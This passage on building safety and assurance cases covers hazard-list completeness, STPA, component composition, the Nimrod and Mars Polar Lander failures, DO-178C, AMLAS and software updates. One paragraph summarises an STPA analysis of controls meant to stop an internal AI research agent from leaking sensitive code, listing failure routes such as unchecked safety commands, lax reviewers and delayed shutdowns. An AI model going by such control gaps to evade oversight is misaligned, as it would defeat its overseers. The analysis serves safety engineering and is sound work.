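Two overlapping lists also provide a way to estimate how many hazards both teams missed. The technique, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist estimates the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and later checking what share of a new catch is marked.

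Suppose that one team finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, with 24 in common. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the hazards there are, then its 30 hazards are 60% of the total, and the total is 50. In general:

estimated total = (number on first list × number on second list) / number on both lists

Here, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50 hazards. Together, the teams know of 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different hazards, so an estimated four are missing.

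Potts and colleagues used a version of this formula that corrects for small samples, and counted each partial match as half a match. They estimated that the service had about 190 risks. The two groups had found about 110 between them, so about 80 were on neither list. The estimate of 190 is rough, partly because it depends on what counts as the same risk. Counting partial matches as full ones would reduce it to about 150, while ignoring them would increase it to about 260.

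A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other hazard to be on the second list. Usually it is more likely, because some hazards are obvious to everyone. Suppose a hall has 30 obvious hazards, of which each team finds 80%, and 40 obscure ones, of which each team finds 10%. On average, each team lists 24 + 4 = 28 hazards, and the lists have 19.2 + 0.4 = 19.6 in common. The estimate is 28 × 28 / 19.6 = 40, although the hall has 70. The teams would believe they had missed about four hazards when they had missed about 34.

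The London groups had a blind spot of this kind. Both worked from the same description of the service's tasks, which left out anything beyond the service's direct control. But investigations of past incidents and interviews with staff indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services. Both lists largely omitted poor communication with family doctors and other services, as well as the choice and checking of the blood-testing machines. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety. The HFMEA group raised whether patients understood their treatment, but left it off the final list because it did not fit the structure of the analysis. Hazards that both groups miss appear in neither list, and so not in the overlap, which means they don't change the estimate however many there are.

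Capture-recapture is therefore better for detecting a poor hazard list than for confirming a good one. If two independent teams' lists barely overlap, at least one team has missed many hazards. Near-complete agreement may mean that both teams were thorough, or that both worked from a floor plan that omitted the loading bay. The estimate also doesn't account for severity, and a single missed hazard could be fatal.

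### Looking for unsafe commands

A team that looks for hazards by asking how each component could break will miss accidents in which nothing breaks. One example is the robot that stops for a person and then sets off again. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding this kind of hazard. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four stages:

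1. Analysts name the losses that people want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard here is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including people and organisations, with the commands going one way and the feedback going the other.
3. They take each command and ask how it could become an unsafe control action, which is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context.
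4. They work out why each unsafe control action might happen, or why a correct command might have no effect.

Four questions guide the third stage. For the planner's command to brake, they might produce the following answers:

| Question about the command | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| What if the planner does not give it? | The planner lets the robot continue towards a person |
| What if giving it causes a hazard? | The planner orders hard braking on a wet floor, and the robot slides sideways into someone |
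| What if the timing or order is wrong? | The planner orders braking 2 s after the detector sees a person |
| What if it lasts for the wrong time? | The planner releases the brake while the person is still in the way |

A traditional analysis could find all of these, but the questions make it harder to skip one. The answer about releasing the brake leads directly to the case where the robot sets off again. In the fourth stage, the analysts would ask why the planner released the brake and find that it treats "no person detected" as "no person there".

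Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent. In the scenario, an AI company uses a language model for internal research work and wants to prevent it from leaking sensitive code. Mylius identified technical, human and organisational causes, including a safety command that fails without anyone checking whether it worked, a human reviewer who approves something they should have rejected, and staff who delay a shutdown because of commercial pressure. A list of component failures could easily omit that delay, since the shutdown mechanism itself works.

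This shows that the method can be used on such a system, but not that it finds more than other methods would. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding things it left out was not a hard test. Mylius followed one of 18 listed hazards through to the causes of four selected unsafe control actions, and did not compare the results with those of a second team or method. Mylius accepts that other systematic approaches might have reached similar results, and recommends that AI companies run a pilot study that tracks both the cost and any new hazards found. Google has run a pilot on the reliability of its own services, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. According to Google, finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

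An author can build a safety case directly from the results. The top claim splits into losses, each loss into hazards, and so on down to the causes of each unsafe control action. Each split needs a complete list. The four questions help complete one of these lists, but only for commands on the diagram. If the analysts leave out the cleaning crew, nobody will ask what happens when the cleaners wet the floor during the robot's busiest hour. The London groups' task description had the same weakness, so a team using STPA also needs an outsider to question the diagram.

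### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and caught fire on a hot air duct. The danger had developed in stages. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, its successor company connected more hot-air equipment in about 1979, and the permanent refuelling system was added in about 1989. Fuel and hot ducts are both normal on an aircraft, but having them in the same compartment created the danger. AAPWG, a British working group on ageing aircraft, notes that many aircraft entered service before zonal hazard analysis was established, and that later modifications may have invalidated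 the analyses that did exist.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence's project team finished a safety case for the Nimrod in 2005, the year before the accident. BAE Systems prepared the first two phases and the project team prepared the third, with the defence firm QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case listed a fire caused by the duct as Hazard H73, but BAE Systems left it "Open" and "Unclassified". It left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The project team later rated H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology reports that Baber, who had led the team, said it had graded such an explosion as "improbable" and should have graded it higher. QinetiQ approved BAE Systems' work without reading any of the company's reports.

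The main failure was that nobody had shown that the hazard of a duct fire was under control. The list mentioned this hazard, so a reviewer who checked only for that entry would have been satisfied. The analysis was also incomplete. It did not address the fire risk from the refuelling system or, as Haddon-Cave (2017) says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the lack of a fire suppression system in the compartment.

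Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But fuel had leaked repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s, and part of the hot-air system had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew most about its condition, but they had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave believes that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. This is a judgement made with hindsight, but it is more plausible because the open entry for H73 shows that someone had thought of the duct.

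Haddon-Cave wants to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and have them argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". This would discourage people from starting with the conclusion. If the parent claim is only that every identified hazard is under control, the subclaims prove it without a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete. But the parent claim then no longer covers hazards that nobody identified, and the people who fly in the aircraft, or walk through the warehouse, are exposed to those too. In the worked example in *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's current manual on safety cases for aircraft, the claim that flying orders mitigate the hazards still depends on an assumption that the team has identified all credible hazards. The manual tells authors to justify that assumption elsewhere in the safety case.

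## Splitting by component

A list of parts is easier to complete than a list of hazards, because engineers can check it against the drawings, the purchase orders and the machine itself. An author who splits the robot's safety claim by component can be fairly sure that the list includes every part, including the wireless link and the battery.

But the property also has to carry over from the parts to the whole, which is harder here than it was with floor surfaces. Each part of the robot has its own claim, about distance, time or deceleration, rather than sharing the claim "The robot does not strike a person." The author needs a rule for deriving the claim about the robot from the claims about its parts.

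A property is compositional if it follows from the properties of the parts and a known rule for combining them. It is emergent if it does not follow from the author's claims about the individual parts.

### Delays and other simple sums

Weight is the easiest case. Parts of 60 kg, 25 kg and 15 kg make a robot of 100 kg, however the engineers bolt them together. Delay also follows a simple rule, but that rule depends on how the parts are connected.

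Suppose the detector takes 0.2 s to report a person, the planner 0.2 s to order braking and the brake 0.1 s to engage. Each starts when the one before it finishes, so the robot reacts in 0.5 s. Suppose a second detector runs alongside the first and takes 0.3 s. If the planner waits for both reports, it starts at 0.3 s and the total rises to 0.6 s. If it acts on whichever report comes first, the total is still 0.5 s.

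Waiting time is easy to forget. If the planner looks for new reports only every 0.3 s, a report may wait almost that long to be read, and the original chain can take nearly 0.8 s even though every device is as fast as its subclaim requires. The side-claim therefore has to describe the connections between the devices as well as list them. With that description, an engineer can calculate the total time without building the robot, and a few trials of the finished machine will show whether the calculation left something out.

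### Privacy loss

Some properties get worse as parts accumulate, but at a known rate. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about any one person, is a good example. Take two data sets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data. A method *M* of publishing results has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

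Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*]

A small ε means that the results would look much the same whatever that person's data said.

Suppose a warehouse manager asks staff whether they have ever stepped in front of a moving robot to save time. Before the manager sees an answer, a program keeps it with probability 0.622 and reverses it with probability 0.378. A "yes" is 0.622 / 0.378 ≈ 1.65 times as likely from someone who has done it as from someone who hasn't. Since e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, the privacy loss is 0.5. If the manager initially thought a worker was equally likely to have done it or not, a "yes" would make the manager 62% sure that the worker had.

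A month later the manager repeats the survey, and the program makes a fresh random choice. Two "yes" answers have probability 0.622² ≈ 0.387 if the truth is yes and 0.378² ≈ 0.143 if it is no. The ratio is now about 2.72, or e^1.0, and the manager is 73% sure the truth is yes. Under basic composition, the probabilities of separate releases multiply, so the exponents add, and two releases at 0.5 give at most 1.0. Ten surveys give at most 5, and ten "yes" answers in a row would make the manager more than 99% sure.

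The sum is an upper limit. If the program had stored its first altered answer and given it again, the second survey would have revealed nothing new. In an assurance case, if there are at most two releases, "each release loses at most 0.5" proves "the system loses at most 1.0", but not "the system loses at most 0.5". The author has to count releases by everyone who uses the data, including other departments.

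### A secret split in two

Other properties have no such rule. Suppose a device holds a secret bit, which is 0 or 1, and generates a random bit. One part outputs the "exclusive or" of the two bits, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Another part outputs the random bit.

| Secret bit | Random bit | Output of part 1 | Output of part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
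| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Whatever the secret is, part 1 is equally likely to output 0 or 1, so a person who sees only that output learns nothing. The same is true of part 2. But a person who sees both outputs learns the secret, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The list of parts is complete, and "this part reveals nothing about the secret" is true of each, yet the device reveals the whole secret. The author can't budget for this loss part by part, as with privacy, because each part alone reveals nothing.

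Checking the parts in pairs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two parts output independent random bits, and a third outputs the exclusive or of those bits and the secret. The two random bits don't depend on the secret, and the third output combined with either one is still masked by the other, so no pair reveals anything, but all three together reveal the secret. This works with any number of parts, so the whole system may leak the secret even when no smaller group of parts does.

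The subclaims fail here because they describe each output separately and omit that two parts use the same random bit. If the author had written down exactly what each part outputs, a one-line derivation would have shown the leak.

### Noninterference

Security researchers ran into a similar problem with computers that serve both people who are cleared to see secrets and people who aren't. Noninterference is the property that nothing the cleared users do affects what the uncleared users see. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that, once the property is extended to machines that behave partly at random, a network may lack it even if every computer in the network has it.

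In an example modeled on McCullough's, two machines each receive secret messages, send secret messages of their own at random, and count both kinds. At the end, each machine publicly announces whether its total is odd or even. One machine's announcement alone reveals nothing about the messages it received, because it may have sent either an odd or an even number.

Suppose an engineer connects the machines so that each sends all its secret messages to the other, while cleared users send messages to the first machine only. Every message between the machines adds one to both counts, so the counts differ only by the number of messages from cleared users. If a cleared user sends a single message, one machine announces "odd" and the other "even", and any uncleared user who hears both knows that a cleared user has been active. Like the random bit in the last example, the traffic between the machines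 hides the secret in each announcement but cancels out when someone compares the two.

The loop between the machines is essential. If the second machine sent its random messages somewhere else, only its own count would include them, and those messages would hide the difference. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that connecting machines without feedback preserves noninterference, and gave a way of connecting them with feedback that also preserves it.

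The author can also choose a different property for the parts. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness, which also limits what users can infer about secrets. Any collection of restrictive systems forms a restrictive system when connected. The two counting machines are not secure as a pair, so at least one of them must lack this property.

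So an author who claims noninterference for each machine also has to show that the network has no feedback, or that the engineers connected it to handle feedback. The author could cite a theorem instead by claiming restrictiveness, but would then have to prove a stronger claim about every machine.

### Fairness

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, found the same difficulty in software that makes decisions about people. They mainly use individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar with respect to a task have similar chances. If *D*(*u*, *v*) measures how different two people *u* and *v* are for that task, from 0 to 1, their probabilities of a positive decision may differ by at most *D*(*u*, *v*).

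Their running example is online advertising. Suppose an employer and a grocery delivery firm compete for the only advert space on a web page. Ann and Ben are equally qualified for the job, so the employer has to bid for their attention with the same probability. Ann buys far more groceries than Ben, so the grocery firm is allowed to treat them differently. When both firms bid, the grocery firm offers more and wins.

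| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the grocery firm bids | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability that the employer bids | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of seeing the job advert | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |

Ben is four times as likely as Ann to see the job advert, though both firms have treated everyone fairly by the definition. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks for which people differ, some fair bidders become unfair in combination, whatever rule the website uses to choose between bids, but not that all do. Ann and Ben would have seen the job advert equally often if the grocery firm had bid for them with equal probability. But Dwork and Ilvento expect the problem to be common, and they cite an empirical study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which high demand for certain groups' attention led to uneven delivery of an advert intended to be gender-neutral.

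Their simplest remedy is to pick a firm at random and then let only that firm decide whether to bid. If each firm has an even chance of being picked, Ann and Ben each see the job advert with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Neither firm has to change its software, but the space stays empty more often. Ann's probability of seeing no advert rises from 0.1 to 0.35.

Unfairness can also build up without any competition. Suppose two similar students have chances of 0.1 and 0.2 at each college, and the definition allows a gap of 0.1. Each applies to three colleges, which decide independently. Each student wants at least one place, and their chances of getting one are 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27 and 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49, so the gap more than doubles. For two stronger students, with chances of 0.8 and 0.9 at each college, the gap would almost vanish.

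Dwork and Ilvento show that composition can help as well as harm, since parts that look unfair can sometimes form a fair system. They conclude that, without an understanding of the whole system, tests of individual components can't safely be used to judge it either fair or unfair.

### Interactions that nobody listed

The author could see how the parts were connected in these examples, but often the problem is a connection that nobody knew about. Rushby describes this pattern in *On Emergent Misbehavior*. Engineers verify that components A and B together deliver property P, and that A and C together deliver property Q. When they assemble all three, P fails, even though A and B are working correctly and C is doing everything Q requires.

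On the robot, let A be the onboard computer, B the brake and C a program that updates the map of the hall. With only A and B running, the robot reacts to a person within 0.5 s. With only A and C running, the map is always up to date. When all three run at once, the map program occupies the processor at busy moments and the reaction takes 1.6 s. The robot then travels 3.2 m before it brakes and 1 m while braking, and this total of 4.2 m is more than the 4 m available.

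This is consistent with the logical rule that a conclusion still follows when another premise is added, because the engineers established P only for a robot without a map program, and the robot in the hall has one. A subclaim that A and B ensure P whatever else is on board would still hold if C were added, but nobody could test it against every possible C. A more practical subclaim would state what the computer needs from other components, for example that no other program may hold the processor for more than 0.1 s.

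Rushby says the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines because of this pattern. In *Composing Safe Systems?* (2011), he attributes most failures in systems built from components to unintended or incorrect interactions. He notes in *Composition of Critical Properties* that in most systems almost every component can indirectly affect every other, so many interactions are possible. Engineers can prevent some interactions inside a computer, for instance by giving each program its own memory and share of processor time, but they can't prevent interactions through the physical world in this way. In 2000, for example, debris from a burst Concorde tyre led to a ruptured fuel tank and a fatal fire.

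Rushby distinguishes missing interactions from missing requirements. For example, ten robots may each stop for people correctly but together block a fire exit. The decomposition of "no robot strikes a person" is sound, but nobody made a claim about exits. Such a claim may be hard to think of while looking at one robot, because only a group can block the exit.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999. It stopped transmitting before entering the atmosphere, as planned, and nobody heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the programme, appointed a board to investigate. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the software most probably shut down the engines while the lander was still 40 m above the ground.

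Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the surface. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a landing. But the legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 m, and the jolt produced a false signal, typically lasting 5 to 33 milliseconds. Any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to give two positive readings.

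The designers intended the software to ignore signals received above 40 m. The software held back the shutdown command until the lander reached that height, but it kept its record of the false landing. At 40 m it checked the sensors, which by now correctly showed no contact, and classed them as healthy. It then acted on the old record and cut the engines. The lander was descending at about 13 m/s. Falling the last 40 m under Martian gravity, about 3.7 m/s², it would have hit the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 m/s, instead of the intended 2.4 m/s.

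In Rushby's scheme, A is the software, B the sensors and C the mechanism that unfolds the legs. In tests, the software correctly ignored a sensor stuck in the "on" position, the sensors registered a landing when technicians pushed up on the footpads, and the legs unfolded properly. The lander could crash without any part breaking, because the brief false signal was normal for these sensors. Engineers had seen it in a leg test in June 1997.

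Two weeks after that test, a group reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. The requirements for the whole lander prohibited using sensor data until the lander was near the ground, but they didn't mention false signals, and the prohibition was never included in the software requirements. The software could therefore pass every test of its written requirements. In June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs with the software running. This test might have exposed the flaw, but the sensors were wired incorrectly. The engineers fixed the wiring and repeated the footpad test, but not the leg test.

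The fault could still have been caught before the landing, when a team of more than 50 senior JPL engineers analyzed how the descent could fail, including through a premature touchdown signal. The manufacturer's description of the software and its testing left them unconcerned. As with the duct fire on the Nimrod, the hazard had been identified, but the argument that it was under control was wrong.

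An engineer found the flaw while testing the next lander. The engineer pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised that the engines still shut down. Adding one line of code to clear the old record fixes the flaw.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so JPL could not confirm that premature shutdown destroyed it, and lists six other plausible causes, including a landing on ground too rough to survive. The evidence for premature shutdown comes from tests. Engineers unfolded the next lander's legs twice at Martian temperatures, and each time at least one sensor gave a false signal long enough to cause it. Even if something else destroyed the lander, these tests show that an argument split by component could have made true subclaims about the legs, the sensors and the software's written requirements and still been wrong about the landing.

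### Safety goals for the parts of a car

A designer who splits a safety goal by component usually has to translate it first, because a goal like "no collision" makes sense for a car but not for its brake, steering or engine. In *Indirect Control Path Analysis and Goal Coverage Strategies* (2008), Black and Koopman proposed a method for turning system goals into component goals. In *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems* (2009), they gave a mathematical account of when such a translation succeeds.

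As Rushby summarises their approach, the designer looks for local goals that are together equivalent to the system's goal:

system goal ⇔ goal 1 and … and goal *n*

If the designer can find them, the system goal is composable. If it is emergent, the equivalence needs a further element X that nobody has been able to specify:

system goal ⇔ goal 1 and … and goal *n* and X

The designer then tries to make X as small as possible. In the robot's component split, X included the delay on the wireless link until someone noticed that delay.

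An assurance case needs the local goals to entail the system goal (the right-to-left direction), but equivalence also requires that no local goal be stricter than necessary (left to right). The robot's split also fails this second requirement. If the brake achieves only 1.9 m/s², it misses its goal of 2 m/s², but the robot still stops in about 2.05 m and hits nobody. An overly strict local goal may cost money and cause false alarms, but it doesn't make the safety argument unsound.

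Black and Koopman tried their method on a semi-autonomous car. They derived safety goals for its key subsystems and then ran monitors in an implementation of the vehicle, some watching for violations of the system's goals and others for violations of the subsystems' goals. Comparing the two kinds of monitor gives four possible outcomes:

| | A subsystem monitor reports a violation | No subsystem monitor reports one |
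|---|---|---|
| The car violates its safety goal | The local goals caught the problem | The local goals missed it |
| The car meets its safety goal | A local goal is stricter than needed, or something else made up for the fault | Nothing is wrong |

The subsystem monitors caught some of the car's violations and missed others. Assuming the monitors worked, each miss is a counterexample to the decomposition, the kind a reviewer would otherwise have to imagine. The monitors also revealed some safety-related errors that people testing the car might not have noticed. This was one vehicle with one set of goals, so the result is weak evidence of how large X would be in another design. But the comparison is a useful test for any component split, because it can expose a missing subclaim before anyone knows what the subclaim should be. It can only do this in situations the car actually meets.

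Rushby considers the approach "based on an impoverished view" of how local goals combine when components interact. An example in CPS Workshop's *Safety Critical Design Process (& ISO 26262)* (2011), slides to which Koopman contributed, shows why a plain list of goals may not be enough. The car ahead speeds up to avoid a merging vehicle. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, would also speed up, while the collision avoidance system would slow down. Each system is safe by itself, but the car can have only one speed. Adding a third goal to the list wouldn't help, because the first two already conflict. The designers need a rule for which system takes priority, but a split by component has no obvious place for it, since it belongs to neither system.

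### Is safety emergent?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that safety is always a property of the whole system. Control, a trade magazine for industrial engineers, quotes her as calling it "an emergent property that arises when components interact within a larger context". She says that accidents increasingly happen when nothing has failed, because of faults in the design or in how components interact, and that software and tighter connections between parts are making this worse. Adding spare components doesn't help prevent such accidents. Leveson wants engineers to treat safety as a control problem, the idea behind STPA's search for unsafe commands.

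On this view, analyzing parts separately relies on three assumptions that modern systems often break. Each part must behave the same in the system as it does alone, the system must have no important feedback loops, and engineers must be able to examine interactions two at a time. The map program broke the first assumption, the counting machines broke the second, and the three-part secret broke the third.

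Rushby agrees that systems have properties their components lack, but suspects that there is "more glitter than substance" in the word "emergence". He argues that a property is emergent only relative to what people currently know. Traffic jams look emergent if a model includes only each car's preferred speed. If the model also includes the rule that a fast car in heavy traffic can't overtake a slow one and has to brake, it predicts jams. He thinks failures that seem to come from nowhere all result from ignorance of the requirements, of everything the components can do or of how they interact.

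The secret bit example supports Rushby's logical point. The leak followed from a full description of the two outputs, though not from the claim that "each part reveals nothing". So whether a property is emergent can depend on which claims the author has made about the parts, and better claims can make it compositional.

If Leveson is right, an assurance case should begin with limits on the behaviour of the whole system and show what enforces each one. Evidence that every component is reliable would be no substitute. If emergence is ignorance, an author can keep the split by component and add a subclaim for each interaction that someone discovers. But Rushby doesn't expect the discoveries to end. Widespread "emergent misbehavior" seems inevitable to him as engineers build systems from parts they don't fully understand, and he thinks the old approach of reasoning from the parts upwards may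 no longer be appropriate.

In practice, Leveson's warning is hard to escape even for someone who prefers Rushby's explanation. Drawings can confirm that a parts list is complete, but no drawing shows all the ways the parts might affect one another. The robot's case can therefore list every component and still leave the same uncertainty as a list of hazards. Trials of the complete robot, with every program running and the hall at its busiest, reduce that uncertainty because they can reveal interactions nobody has thought of.

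## Splitting by life-cycle phase or by attribute

Trials of the complete robot show how it behaved on the day of the trials. Later, someone may fit new brake pads, repaint the floor or install new software. A split by life-cycle phase allows for such changes by giving each stage of the robot's life its own subclaim.

Sometimes the stages are periods of time. For a nuclear reactor, Rushby suggests one subclaim about safety in operation and another about the plan for disposing of the plant. This works like the split by floor surface. If every moment belongs to a listed period and the plant is safe throughout each period, it is always safe.

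The stages of development are different. A requirements document can't strike anyone, so its subclaim matters only because the next one relies on it.

| Phase | Subclaim | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A robot that keeps to 2 m/s, detects a standing person at 4 m, reacts in 0.5 s, slows at 2 m/s² and waits for the person to leave does not strike that person | The description of the hall is correct |
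| Design | The chosen parts, connected as drawn, can meet those figures | The figures are the right ones |
| Building and training | The robot matches the drawings, and the detector has learned from suitable images | The design can work |
| Verification | The finished robot meets the figures in tests | The robot in the tests is the one staff will use |
| Operation | Staff keep the robot and the hall within the tested conditions | The tests were sound |
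| Update | Each new version still meets the figures | Test results that nobody repeats still apply |

The side-claim for this chain is that each stage started from the previous stage's output and that no later stage undid an earlier result. The second part is easy to forget because a test report remains a true record of the tests even after the robot has changed.

### DO-178C as an argument

DO-178C, the guideline for aircraft software, relies on a similar chain. Engineers turn the requirements on a system into requirements on its software, refine those, and eventually produce the code that the computer runs. Treating each level as the set of behaviours it allows, the argument is

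running code ⊆ software requirements ⊆ system requirements ⊆ safe behaviour

Any behavior of the running code then belongs to every set to the right, so it is safe. The second link failed for the Mars Polar Lander because its software requirements omitted the rule against using sensor data too early.

DO-178C covers only the first two links. Rushby interprets its top claim as correctness, meaning that the software does what the system requirements specify. Other guidelines cover the last link, and if that link fails, correct software can still be dangerous. The links also depend on programmers telling the systems engineers when they discover a situation that the system requirements don't cover, so that the engineers can decide whether to add a requirement.

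Rushby reconstructed the second link from DO-178C's review objectives. Its two main subclaims are that the software requirements comply with the system requirements and are traceable to them. The other five objectives are that the software requirements are accurate and consistent, are verifiable, follow the project's standards, and suit the computer that will run the program, and that the algorithms are accurate.

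The last of these looks ahead to a later phase. Rushby saw why that was necessary when he worked on a proposed change to the Space Shuttle's software, a new method for choosing which three thrusters to fire. The system requirements came from the simulation program that engineers had used to check the method, and they specified the program's three nested loops. Many months later, the team found that the Shuttle's old computers could not run those loops in the few milliseconds available. The software requirements had to follow the system requirements, so the programmers could not choose a faster method.

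If earlier and later subclaims rely on each other, the argument may become circular. Rushby's solution is to read a step's subclaims in order, assuming only the earlier ones. He also keeps claims about the computer narrow, such as how often it runs a task and for how long. Engineers then need to re-examine the requirements only when those figures change, rather than after every change to the computer.

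### Does following a process prove anything about the product?

"The software requirements comply with the system requirements" is a claim about the product, while "The engineers followed the project's standards" is about the process. The second claim could be true even if the engineers had forgotten the brake, so following a process doesn't guarantee that the product has a given property, though it may make it more likely.

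Rushby demonstrates this by replacing traceability, one of the two main subclaims, with the accuracy of the algorithms. The argument no longer works, and he finds that no extra evidence of quality can repair it. With the two original subclaims, one of his versions is already deductive without such evidence. That evidence belongs lower down in the argument, as support for the review.

The objectives also don't seem to amount to a proof, because their number varies with how critical the software is. DO-178B, the previous version of the guideline, had 66 objectives for the most critical software but only 28 for software whose failure would be minor. If meeting 28 were enough to prove software correct, the other 38 would be unnecessary. The longer list is more likely meant to provide more confidence where a mistake would do more harm.

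It is easy to substitute a process claim for a product claim. In *CLARISSA*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate concretion by replacing "is correct" with "satisfies DO-178C". The new claim is more precise but different, and they note that compliance makes it hard to judge how much confidence the system deserves.

The GSN standard's example has a related problem. It supports "the system is acceptably safe" with one subclaim that the system's hazards are under control and another that engineers developed its software to a suitable integrity level (a grade of rigour). Rushby objects that nothing connects the subclaim about hazards to the one about a development method. His revision moves the second subclaim down to the analysis of how likely each hazard is, where the rigour of development is the reason to believe the assumed rate of software failure. A reader can then assess whether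 that rigour justifies the rate.

### AMLAS and its six stages

A learned component needs extra phases, because much of its behaviour comes from data rather than from a written specification. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method from the University of York with six stages:

1. Scoping: decide which of the system's safety requirements apply to the learned component.
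2. Requirements: translate these into requirements that engineers can test on a model.
3. Data: specify, collect and check the data.
4. Learning: train the model and test it during development.
5. Verification: check the model on inputs that were not in its training data.
6. Deployment: install the model in the system and test it there.

The top claim is that the component satisfies its safety requirements in a defined environment. This claim splits first into development and deployment, and the development branch covers requirements, data, learning and verification.

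Documents and data sets, each labelled with a letter, link the stages, and the output of one stage becomes the input of another. For example, the model's safety requirements, labelled H, determine what data the team needs. A reviewer can follow the letters to check that each stage used what an earlier one produced. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking, counts 34 such items.

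The letters show that one stage used another's output, but not that it preserved that output's meaning. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. The detector must find a sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 m of it, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position. The second stage replaces these requirements with a single one, a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90. This score, from 0 to 1, combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are right and how well it locates the signs.

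Suppose a detector finds the sign in 93% of frames, locates it perfectly and never gives a false report. It scores about 0.93 and passes the 0.90 threshold, although it misses the 95% target. Paterson and colleagues ask for a justification that a passing score guarantees all three original requirements, but here that justification would fail because 0.90 is too low to guarantee the first.

AMLAS also calls for teams to repeat earlier stages. If verification shows that the detector fails in fog, the team may collect foggy images and train it again. The earlier test results then describe a model that is no longer in use. If the team trains the new model on the images that revealed the fault, it can't use those images to test how the model performs in unfamiliar fog.

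The method leaves two gaps for other parts of the safety case to fill. First, it assumes that engineers have identified the right safety requirements for the component, which is a matter for the wider system's safety case. York's separate guidance on whole systems sits above AMLAS, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*. Second, the six stages end with deployment, but the system may run for years afterwards.

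### When an update undoes an earlier result

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide a separate template for changes to autonomous systems. Its main subclaims are that the agreed changes are adequate, that engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate.

Together, claims like these can support a proof by mathematical induction. If version 1 is safe, and each update to a safe version produces another safe version, then every version is safe. The second condition is much harder to establish than the first, because it covers updates that nobody has planned yet.

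A recent aircraft incident shows how an update can fail this condition. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly pitched nose-down in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. Airbus (2025) found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. The affected aircraft ran software version L104 on a flight-control computer. The aviation news site AeroMorning reports that the repair aimed to restore the previous version, L103+, and calls this a paradox because L104 was meant as an improvement.

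The mechanism was unclear at first. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, pointed out that the European regulator had told operators to "replace or modify" each affected computer but had not mentioned L103+. The weakness might therefore have been in hardware that differed between the versions. Whether it was in hardware or software, experience with the older version was not enough to show that the newer one was safe. The regulator also banned operators from putting an affected computer back into a repaired aircraft, which in effect made "nothing later undoes this repair" a rule.

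An update could break the robot's case in a similar way. Suppose the robot keeps stopping for coat stands, so engineers update the detector to report a person only when it is more certain. In tests, false alarms fall and the detector still finds everyone, but nobody measures the detection distance, which has dropped from 4 m to 1.8 m. The robot needs 2 m to stop. It travels 1 m while reacting, brakes over the remaining 0.8 m and hits the person at √(2² − 2 × 2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.9 m/s. The original report that the detector works at 4 m is correct only for the old version.

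The engineers knew which setting they had changed, but retraining a model can also alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, as experiments on further training have shown.

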